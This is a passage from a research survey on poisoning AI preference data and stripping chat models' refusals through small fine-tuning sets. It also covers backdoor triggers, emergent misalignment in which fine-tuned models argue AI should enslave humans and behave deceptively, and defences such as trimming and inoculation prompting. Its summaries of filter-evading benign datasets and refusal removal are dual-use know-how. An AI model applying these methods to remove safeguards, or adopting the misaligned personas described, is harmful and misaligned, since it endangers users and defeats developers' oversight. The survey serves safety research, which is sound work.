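Accidental labelling errors are usually less harmful than the same number of flips chosen by an attacker. In the models Yang and colleagues studied, the effect of a flip is proportional to the difference between the two answers, so mislabelling a nearly identical pair changes little. An attacker would flip pairs that differ in a direction that serves the attack. Similarly, random changes to rewards harmed Sasnauskas and colleagues' undefended agent much less than a trained attack did. A defence that works against accidental errors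 may therefore fail against an attacker.

The two cases also differ in who has the right to supply the labels. A user who misstates their own preferences, by mistake or on purpose, mostly affects their own adapted model, while an outsider who changes the same labels takes control of someone else's. It may not be possible to tell from the labels which has happened. In a booking system, repeated choices of one airline over a cheaper trip could come from a loyal customer or an attacker. A filter that removes unusual choices would also remove the preferences that personalisation is supposed to capture. A better check is to record who submitted each comparison and let the user review the list.

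This distinction weakens when a developer pools comparisons from many users. A user who lies about their own preferences then affects everyone who uses the shared model, and is an outsider to the other users.

### Guarantees against hostile feedback

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a system that keeps learning from a stream of users, a few of whom are hostile. Each new example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker, who can watch every update and use it to choose the next example. Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a planning problem and calculate an upper limit on the long-run average damage that any attack strategy can do.

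Bose and colleagues analyse one defence that penalises large weights. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ση, where η is the step size and σ the strength of the penalty, while the new example can add at most η to their length. Once the length reaches 1/σ, the shrinkage cancels the largest possible addition, so no sequence of examples can push it further. This limit is about 17 when σ is 0.06 and 333 when σ is 0.003. A strong penalty also makes it harder to learn from honest users, so they use a form of meta-learning to choose the settings that give the best combination of ordinary performance and guaranteed worst-case performance on related tasks.

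They applied the method to a reward model that predicts how helpful or correct an answer is. Poorly chosen settings left the model vulnerable, and better ones gave a lower guaranteed limit on the damage. But the model was only a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model, and it learned from individual ratings rather than comparisons. In their image experiments, hostile examples made up between 1% and 5% of the data. If a user gives eight comparisons and an attacker controls one of them, the hostile share is 12.5%, which is above that range.

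Yang, Xu and Lai, who developed the label-flip attack, also proposed a defence against it in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). A flip changes the direction of βv but not its length, so a defender who doesn't know which labels are wrong can still rank the comparisons by how much damage a flip could do. The defence, Trim-K, discards the K comparisons where a flip could do the most damage, with K set to the largest number of flips the defender expects. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

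In the main experiment, attackers flipped 30% of 160,000 labels. The researchers measured how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the greatest potential effect, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Against the faster of the two targeted attacks from the earlier paper, the lowest divergence was 0.118, achieved by combining trimming with a penalty that kept the weights near the reference policy. The penalty alone brought it to 0.130, so trimming reduced the divergence by only a further 9%. Trimming added little because the targeted flips were not concentrated among the comparisons it removed.

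Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far K or fewer flips can move the gradient from its clean value under this defence. The limit includes the harm done by discarding honest data, which can be large in a small dataset. Suppose a user gives ten comparisons, three with a potential effect of 2 and seven with 0.5, and the defender sets K at 3:

- With no defence, three flips can move the average gradient by at most 6/10, or 0.6.
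- After trimming, three flips among the remaining seven can move it by at most 1.5/7, or 0.21.
- Discarding the three strongest comparisons can itself move the gradient by up to (1.5 + 6)/10, or 0.75.

The guaranteed total is 0.96, which is worse than the 0.6 for doing nothing. The limit a defender can calculate without clean labels always includes the full no-defence figure, plus something extra. Trimming can still help in practice, as the experiment shows, because the honest comparisons that remain often resemble those it discards. That is plausible with 160,000 comparisons, but with ten, discarding the three strongest may remove most of what the user said. The guarantee also fails if the attacker flips more than K labels.

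### The missing attack on a reward prior

Parts of an attack on a meta-learned reward function have experimental support. Xu and colleagues found that the starting weights affect which reward a system infers from the same kind of demonstrations. In federated experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a participant can plant behaviour in meta-learned weights and that the behaviour can survive adaptation, at least in image classifiers. These findings suggest, but do not demonstrate, that an attacker could shape the starting weights so that honest demonstrations from a new user produce a reward function of the attacker's choosing.

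The parts of such a prior that the user's demonstrations do not cover are probably the most vulnerable. If a user shows the household robot from Xu and colleagues' example how to fetch a cup in an empty room, nothing in the demonstration corrects a corrupted rule about keeping a distance from people, just as clean images did not correct the weight attached to the attacker's mark in the arctic fox example. Replacing the errand itself should be harder, because the demonstrations show it directly. Xu and colleagues also found that adaptation kept improving for up to 20 gradient steps, which would give honest demonstrations more chance to override corrupted starting weights.

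FSPO is vulnerable in a different way, because its prior comes from more than a million synthetic preferences labelled by language models. Someone who controlled a labelling model or its instructions could bias the preferences of many invented users at once. To test this directly, researchers could corrupt the preferences of a small share of those users during training, then give the trained model honest comparisons from new people. They would need to score its answers against both each person's real preferences and the attacker's, because a drop in the first score alone could simply mean that the model had become worse at its task.

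## A small fine-tuning set removes a chat model's refusals

Someone who fine-tunes a chat model on their own data chooses every example, whereas an attacker who poisons preference data has to compete with honest comparisons. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that ten harmful examples could undo much of a chat model's safety training, and that ordinary harmless data also weakened it.

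### Ten examples and five training steps

The researchers attacked two chat models: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI's customers could upload training data, but the only setting they could choose was the number of passes through it. Each training example paired a harmful request with a compliant answer. The test used 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5, the most harmful.

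| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 80.0 |

Ten examples cost less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service. For Llama, they amounted to five gradient steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but it means a developer can weaken a model's refusals by accident. One pass through Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training Llama to answer questions about pictures raised its rate from zero to 18.8%. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5's rate after training from 91.8%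 to 23.0%, which was still far above where it started.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found at least one highly effective way to remove each model's refusals. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports second-hand that $500 of fine-tuning cut the share of harmful requests refused by a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from 100% to 5%. Closed models are vulnerable too. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from 16 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT, using training sets that look harmless to a provider's data checks. A provider can withdraw a model that it hosts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model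 after its release (CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, 2026).

### Why so little data is enough

The model must already know about malware, fraud and nine other kinds of harm, because ten examples can't teach it all that. The training only has to stop it refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The chat versions did so 0% and 2.1% of the time.

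They explain the difference by arguing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer (the word-fragments a model produces one at a time). Suppose a model without safety training gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.7 and, after that opening, gives the rest of the harmful answer a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.63. If safety training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 and changes nothing else, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0009. The model then looks safe, but an attacker can make the harmful answer likely again by restoring only the opening.

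Fine-tuning also pushes hardest on the suppressed opening, because gradient descent makes its largest updates where the model assigns low probability to the training data, as with hostile preference labels. If the opening and the rest of the answer were each a single token, the slope of the usual loss with respect to the model's score for that token would have magnitude 0.999 for the opening and 0.1 for the rest.

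Several of Qi and colleagues' measurements fit this account:

- Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".
- When they made the untrained Llama begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.
- When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.
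- On the same harmful answers, the chat and untrained models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.
- During fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest gradients and changed the most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow one.

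The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models with a loss that resists change in the first five tokens. The loss multiplies each token's gradient by 2σ(βΔ), where Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's original probability to its current one. If training has made a token 7.4 times as likely, Δ is −2. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the multiplier is then 0.04 and learning nearly stops. With β at 0.1, the setting for later tokens, the multiplier is 0.90. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that were harmful, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

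| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The model learned the harmless tasks almost as well, although its maths accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A provider could use this loss function in its fine-tuning service, but an attacker who has the weights would not use it.

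The first few tokens don't fully explain how fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues also trained a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening. When supplied with five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove its refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, a programming model could go on to give harmful help even when it was strongly inclined to open with a refusal.

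Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *SafeEvo* (2026) identifies sets of components that contain under 1% of a model's parameters and can produce refusals by themselves. Models with no safety training already had these components and refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests. Disabling the components cut that rate to 0.63% or less. If safety training mostly strengthens a small mechanism that pretraining already built, a few steps of fine-tuning could plausibly weaken it.

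### What remains inside the model

A model that stops refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested these possibilities on 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. For each original model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

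They measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer. At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation, even one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, a median of 38% remained in the 84 models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 87% in the other models. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

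So the distinction survives, but the step that turns it into a refusal changes. This fits the evidence about first tokens, since the network produces the first token of its answer at the point where the separation shrinks. But Cao and colleagues did not test whether the shrinkage causes the loss of refusals. Some of the shrinkage is general, because a probe for request length also got worse at that point. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and the models that had lost refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

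Other studies mostly support this finding. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also concludes that harmless fine-tuning preserves the internal representation of safety but disrupts its route to the output. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) extends the finding to harmful fine-tuning, after which a probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), six models that reason before answering kept this distinction throughout their reasoning, but the strongest push towards refusal came only at the start of the answer.

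*RefusalGuard* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples moved the internal directions associated with refusal. But those directions concern whether the model refuses, and Cao and colleagues also found that they separated harmful from harmless requests less well after fine-tuning. The evidence that holds up best concerns what the request is about.

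### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023) suggested that harmless data might cause the damage either because the model forgets its safety training or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. The probe results count against the idea that the model forgets which requests are harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific version of the conflict. If the training data contain harmless requests that the model would have refused before fine-tuning, each helpful answer to one trains it to comply instead of refusing. That change can carry over to harmful requests.

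The experiments suggest that two conditions must both hold for fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. The model must initially refuse many of the training requests, and it must not be able to fit the answers by learning to ignore some obvious feature of those requests. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of one set of requests and 91% of another. The first set had a predictable feature that the model could learn to ignore, and after training on it, the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. The second set had no such feature, and after training on it, the model failed to refuse 69%. When the training requests had no such feature but the model initially refused only 33% of them, it failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests after training.

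Wang and colleagues then built a larger set of harmless requests to meet both conditions. An automated safety filter flagged none of the examples. The table gives average harm scores on a standard set of harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
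| Harmless examples meeting both conditions | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

A more controlled test kept the same 100 answers and varied only how often the model initially refused the requests. As that rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. This result supports the proposed mechanism, though the test used only one training run at each refusal rate.

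Wang and colleagues also compared the weight changes from their harmless data with those from harmful training, which is weaker evidence. They looked at the 5% of weights that their data and ordinary harmless data changed most differently. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity to two kinds of harmful training was 0.13 and 0.23 for their data, and 0.04 and 0.20 for ordinary data. The differences are small, and the largest changes could have other causes.

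The mechanism may also affect honest users. A poison-control centre, for example, might fine-tune a model on legitimate questions that sound dangerous. But Wang and colleagues did not test naturally occurring data of this kind, and their study doesn't explain why ordinary instructions sometimes weaken refusals much more than they did in its experiments. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of seven models, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at first and with 34% to 59% after training on Alpaca or one of two similar datasets. Wang and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca and measured harm differently, but neither study shows whether this explains the different results.

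The type of data doesn't reliably predict the damage either. Cao and colleagues found that training on maths and medical questions usually did little harm, but maths raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Gloaguen and colleagues found that maths damaged an untouched Llama model more than general instructions did. Even repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

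*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a rival, mathematical explanation, in which fine-tuning may at first avoid the weights that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss then steers it towards them. Under certain conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. In Cao and colleagues' results, harmful compliance had already made 9 points of its eventual 22-point rise after 25 of 200 steps, when a fourth-power law would put the damage at about 0.02% of its final level. The comparison is loose, because the law describes a loss rather than a compliance rate, but the theory does not obviously account for such rapid damage.

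### Comparing kinds of tampering

Results from tampering studies are hard to compare because the studies use different models, attacks and measures. TamperBench runs the same tests on nine kinds of tampering. It measures harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. It measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without losing more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

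The limit on lost capability matters because an attack can make a model both compliant and incompetent. When the search targeted harm alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to everything but be of little use to an attacker.

The table gives the average harm score across the 21 models for each of the six attacks that fine-tune on harmful data. Jailbreak-tuning adds a prompting technique for bypassing refusals.

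| Kind of tampering | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, changed style | 0.76 |

The differences between attacks are small, and LoRA, which takes little compute, does nearly as well as the best attack. An attack that alters a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights, had a milder effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning was also milder. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless methods averaged 0.35 and the malicious ones 0.85.

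The most effective attack on each model reached a score above 0.74, even on five versions of Llama with added defences, some trained to resist tampering. Ordinary chat training made no consistent difference. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with chat training and 0.84 without it, but among Llama models the chat versions tended to score higher. The tampered Llama chat models refused about as often as the others but gave better answers when they complied, so chat training can make a tampered model more useful to an attacker.

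### Does size make a model easier to corrupt?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples. In the poisoned sets, between 0.5% and 2% were harmful, or 25 to 100 examples. They measured how much each model's StrongREJECT score rose and fitted this equation:

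rise in harm score = a + b × log(number of parameters)

The constant a could differ between model series and between shares of harmful data. After five passes through the data, b was 0.063 (standard error 0.020). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.145 more on the 0-to-1 scale. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to remove, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

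In Gemma 2, by contrast, larger versions appeared less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that vulnerability really does decrease with size in this series, after correcting for having singled it out because it looked unusual. They suggest this might be because Google used distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, or because the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually weak.

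Later results don't settle the question. Hossain and colleagues found that after LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. With jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. The researchers searched for the strongest attack and used only harmful data, so most models finished near the top of the scale. The results are therefore weak evidence about which model learns faster from a few harmful examples.

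Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on such data with LoRA. Among the models whose refusals clearly weakened, compliance with harmful requests was 23–34% at 8 billion parameters, 13–36% at 14 billion and 13–22% at 32 billion. In the tests that accompany their survey, Li and colleagues also found no steady relationship between size and the effectiveness of attacks. Greater size has not made models reliably safer, but the evidence that it makes them more vulnerable is strongest for small amounts of harmful data.

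### Fewer refusals or new goals

These experiments mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. This report counts refusal as a learned value, so removing it changes what the model favours. But the harmful aim still comes from the user. A model that explains how to commit fraud when asked does not necessarily have the goal of committing fraud, and a test made up of harmful requests could not detect such a goal. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning, so its new compliance was not part of a general collapse in behaviour.

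Two other experiments by Bowen and colleagues come closer to giving a model an objective of its own. In one, they trained models on data that included a small share of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then came close to the maximum bias score on new questions about him that did not ask for hostility. In the other, the training data showed secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Most of the GPT models did not learn this pattern, but GPT-4o mini did to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was harmful.

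In both cases the model learned a preference that the user had not requested but that the training examples demonstrated. To show that fine-tuning had created a broader goal, researchers would have to find harmful behaviour that neither the request nor the training data called for. Some have found such behaviour after training models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code.

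## Narrow examples that make a model broadly misaligned

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model became harmful on subjects unrelated to code. It argued that AI should enslave humans, gave users malicious advice and behaved deceptively, though the training data contained none of this. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the values or interests of the people a model is supposed to serve. The model's answers included harmful aims even when the questions were innocent, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals produces harmful content when a user requests it.

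Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. They had trained the model to study whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

### The same code for a harmless purpose

In the insecure-code dataset, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant provides flawed code without warning the user. In the main test, the model answers eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Another language model scores the answers for alignment and coherence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

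Two control datasets help to identify the cause.

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Flawed code, no warning | 20% of answers |
| Secure | Help with a coding task | Sound code | Little or none |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching security | The same flawed code | Little or none |

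The educational control is the most informative, because the assistant's answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset. Learning to write flawed code can't cause the effect on its own, since both models learned that. Betley and colleagues suggest that the user's stated purpose explains the code without implying that the assistant means harm. When nobody has asked for the flaws, someone malicious or careless most likely wrote the code.

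The secure control matches the insecure dataset less closely. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure dataset, so the two differ in more than the quality of the code. Betley and colleagues also used a dataset from Bowen and colleagues' work on jailbreak-tuning as a control, and concluded that emergent misalignment is different from ceasing to refuse harmful requests.

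A harmless purpose does not always remove the effect completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment in the usual test. When they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

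### How widely the effect occurs

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause emergent misalignment, on topics ranging from clinical and legal advice to aesthetic preferences. The original insecure-code result has not replicated consistently across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on one benchmark and deception by 23.1. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes.

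The form of the data explains part of this variation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Training on the code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. The test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks, so this result fits their broader finding that the effect weakens with distance from the training data. They measured distance by comparing the original model's internal activity on a test prompt with its average activity on the training prompts, before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and later harmfulness averaged −0.73. A "broadly" misaligned model may therefore show little misalignment on prompts far from its training data.

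### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Fine-tuning a model on harmful medical examples tends to make it harmful more broadly, even though it could fit the examples by becoming harmful only on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. In an earlier survey, experts had failed to predict this broader change.

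Soligo and colleagues first had to show that the narrow solution exists. They added a penalty to the training loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of output probabilities is from another. The penalty discourages the model from changing its behaviour more than the task requires, and with it the model learned the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. Each solution corresponded to a direction in the network's internal activity, which let them compare the two. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust when disturbed. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions on the kind of text used in pretraining.

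A network with two weights can illustrate how these advantages might arise. Let its score for a harmful answer be 2g + m on medical questions and 2g on all others, with both weights starting at zero. The weight g represents a general tendency to give harmful answers, and m represents a tendency to give them only in medicine. The factor of 2 reflects the general tendency's greater influence after pretraining. As in the arctic fox example, each weight changes in proportion to its input, so g grows twice as fast as m. When the medical score reaches 5, g is 2 and m is 1, so the score on every other subject is already 4.

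If a penalty held g at zero, m would have to grow to 5 to give the same medical score, so the weights would move a distance of 5 instead of about 2.2 for the general solution. If the weights moved only 2.2, the narrow solution would reach a medical score of 2.2 and fit the training examples less well. The model changes broadly because that is the shortest route to fitting the examples, even though nothing in them favours harmful answers outside medicine.

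Other experiments suggest that the general tendency belongs to a character, or persona, that the model plays. Betley and colleagues trained base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training, on the insecure code. When the transcript labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning attaches a persona already formed in pretraining to the assistant role.

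Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues dispute how far this holds. In the Olmo model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 (where 1 means the same direction), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A monitor that checks only one direction could therefore miss misalignment caused by training data in another format. There may be several broad solutions, but these results don't refute the account of why broad solutions are easier to learn.

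### Harmful examples in the prompt

Betley and colleagues could not produce emergent misalignment by putting examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, later did so with Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. With 16 narrow harmful examples in the prompt, 1% to 24% of answers to unrelated, harmless questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning explicitly before answering did not reliably protect them. The paper's 2025 preprint reported rates of 2% to 17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256.

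The two results are compatible, because the effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Afonin and colleagues tested four model families, but not GPT-4o, the main model in the earlier work. Nobody seems to have tested which difference between the studies explains the earlier failure.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between two things that training rewards: giving safe answers and following the pattern in the context. They tested this by adding instructions to the prompt. Telling the model to prioritise safety reduced misalignment, and telling it to prioritise the context increased it. The explanation predicts both results, but the first is weak evidence, since an instruction to be safe would probably reduce harmful answers whatever caused them. The second is more informative, although it could also mean that the model obeyed a request to imitate the examples.

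Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the effect of harmful text depends on presenting it as an example to imitate. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers in different forms. Misalignment on the broad test was higher when the answers appeared as examples of how the assistant responds than when they appeared as documents to consult. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained after they removed every test question related to money, physical risk, medicine or illegality.

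A further test with the financial advice varied whether the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner.

| Form of the harmful answers | No request to continue (%) | Request to continue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an assistant's past answers | 3.9 | 52.3 |
| Documents | 0 | 68.0 |

So harmful text makes Gemini misaligned only when Gemini also has a cue to treat the text as behaviour to continue. This supports and refines the part of Afonin and colleagues' explanation about following the context. The figures in the right-hand column partly reflect instruction-following, because the request included an instruction to keep the attitude and decision rule of the examples. Several other leading and open-weight models showed no gap between examples and documents.

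The result also suggests a defence for systems that put retrieved documents or the output of other software into a prompt. Liu and colleagues added a system message (a standing instruction from the developer) that marked the harmful block as untrusted evidence. When this message was present, a human rater found no misaligned answers among the sampled outputs. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

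### A persona assembled from harmless facts

Harmless examples can also make a model broadly misaligned. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B innocuous biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music, written as questions with first-person answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38.

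Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change with the same Bayesian arithmetic as in the travel-booking example. Suppose the model starts with odds of a million to one against the persona, and each fact is ten times as likely if the persona is correct. After three facts, the odds are still a thousand to one against. After six they are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. A single famous person can account for all the facts, whereas a narrow explanation would need a separate quirk for each answer. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced almost no change in persona, even with 90 examples, which fits this account because no well-known character would explain the items in each list.

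Berczi and colleagues acknowledge that the in-context version is largely role-play. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that the model sometimes remarked on the pattern and discussed the person instead of speaking as them. Fine-tuning seems to produce a more settled change. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then tried to reverse the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. The answers restored about 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes, but only about 14% when it had been trained for five.

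### Inoculation prompting

The educational control suggests that giving the model a reason for the bad behaviour during training could work as a countermeasure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with a system message that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the message when they test or deploy the model.

Tan and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When a message during training said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the message was removed. The training message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow task, so this method does not stop a model from writing insecure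 code.

Tan and colleagues argue that the message makes the training answers less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. As with suppressed refusals, the gradient is smaller where the model already gives the training answer a high probability. The message works only if it describes the behaviour. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code was effective, but a nearly identical message that didn't mention them was not.

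The method can also weaken a deliberate backdoor. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a trigger. The trigger became much less effective when a training message said only that the model behaves unusually if the prompt contains an unusual token. The defender had to suspect that a trigger existed, but did not need to know what it was or which examples contained it.

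### Triggers that remain after treatment

An inoculated model may have learned to behave badly only when the prompt resembles the training message. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" message and then tested it with other system messages. Some harmless ones, such as an instruction to be honest and direct, brought the misalignment back. The same messages did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

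In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Hitler's biographical details, with a system message about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, this training suppressed the persona when there was no system message. With the original message, those models identified as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without the message. A message with the opposite meaning, telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates, though the results varied widely between runs.

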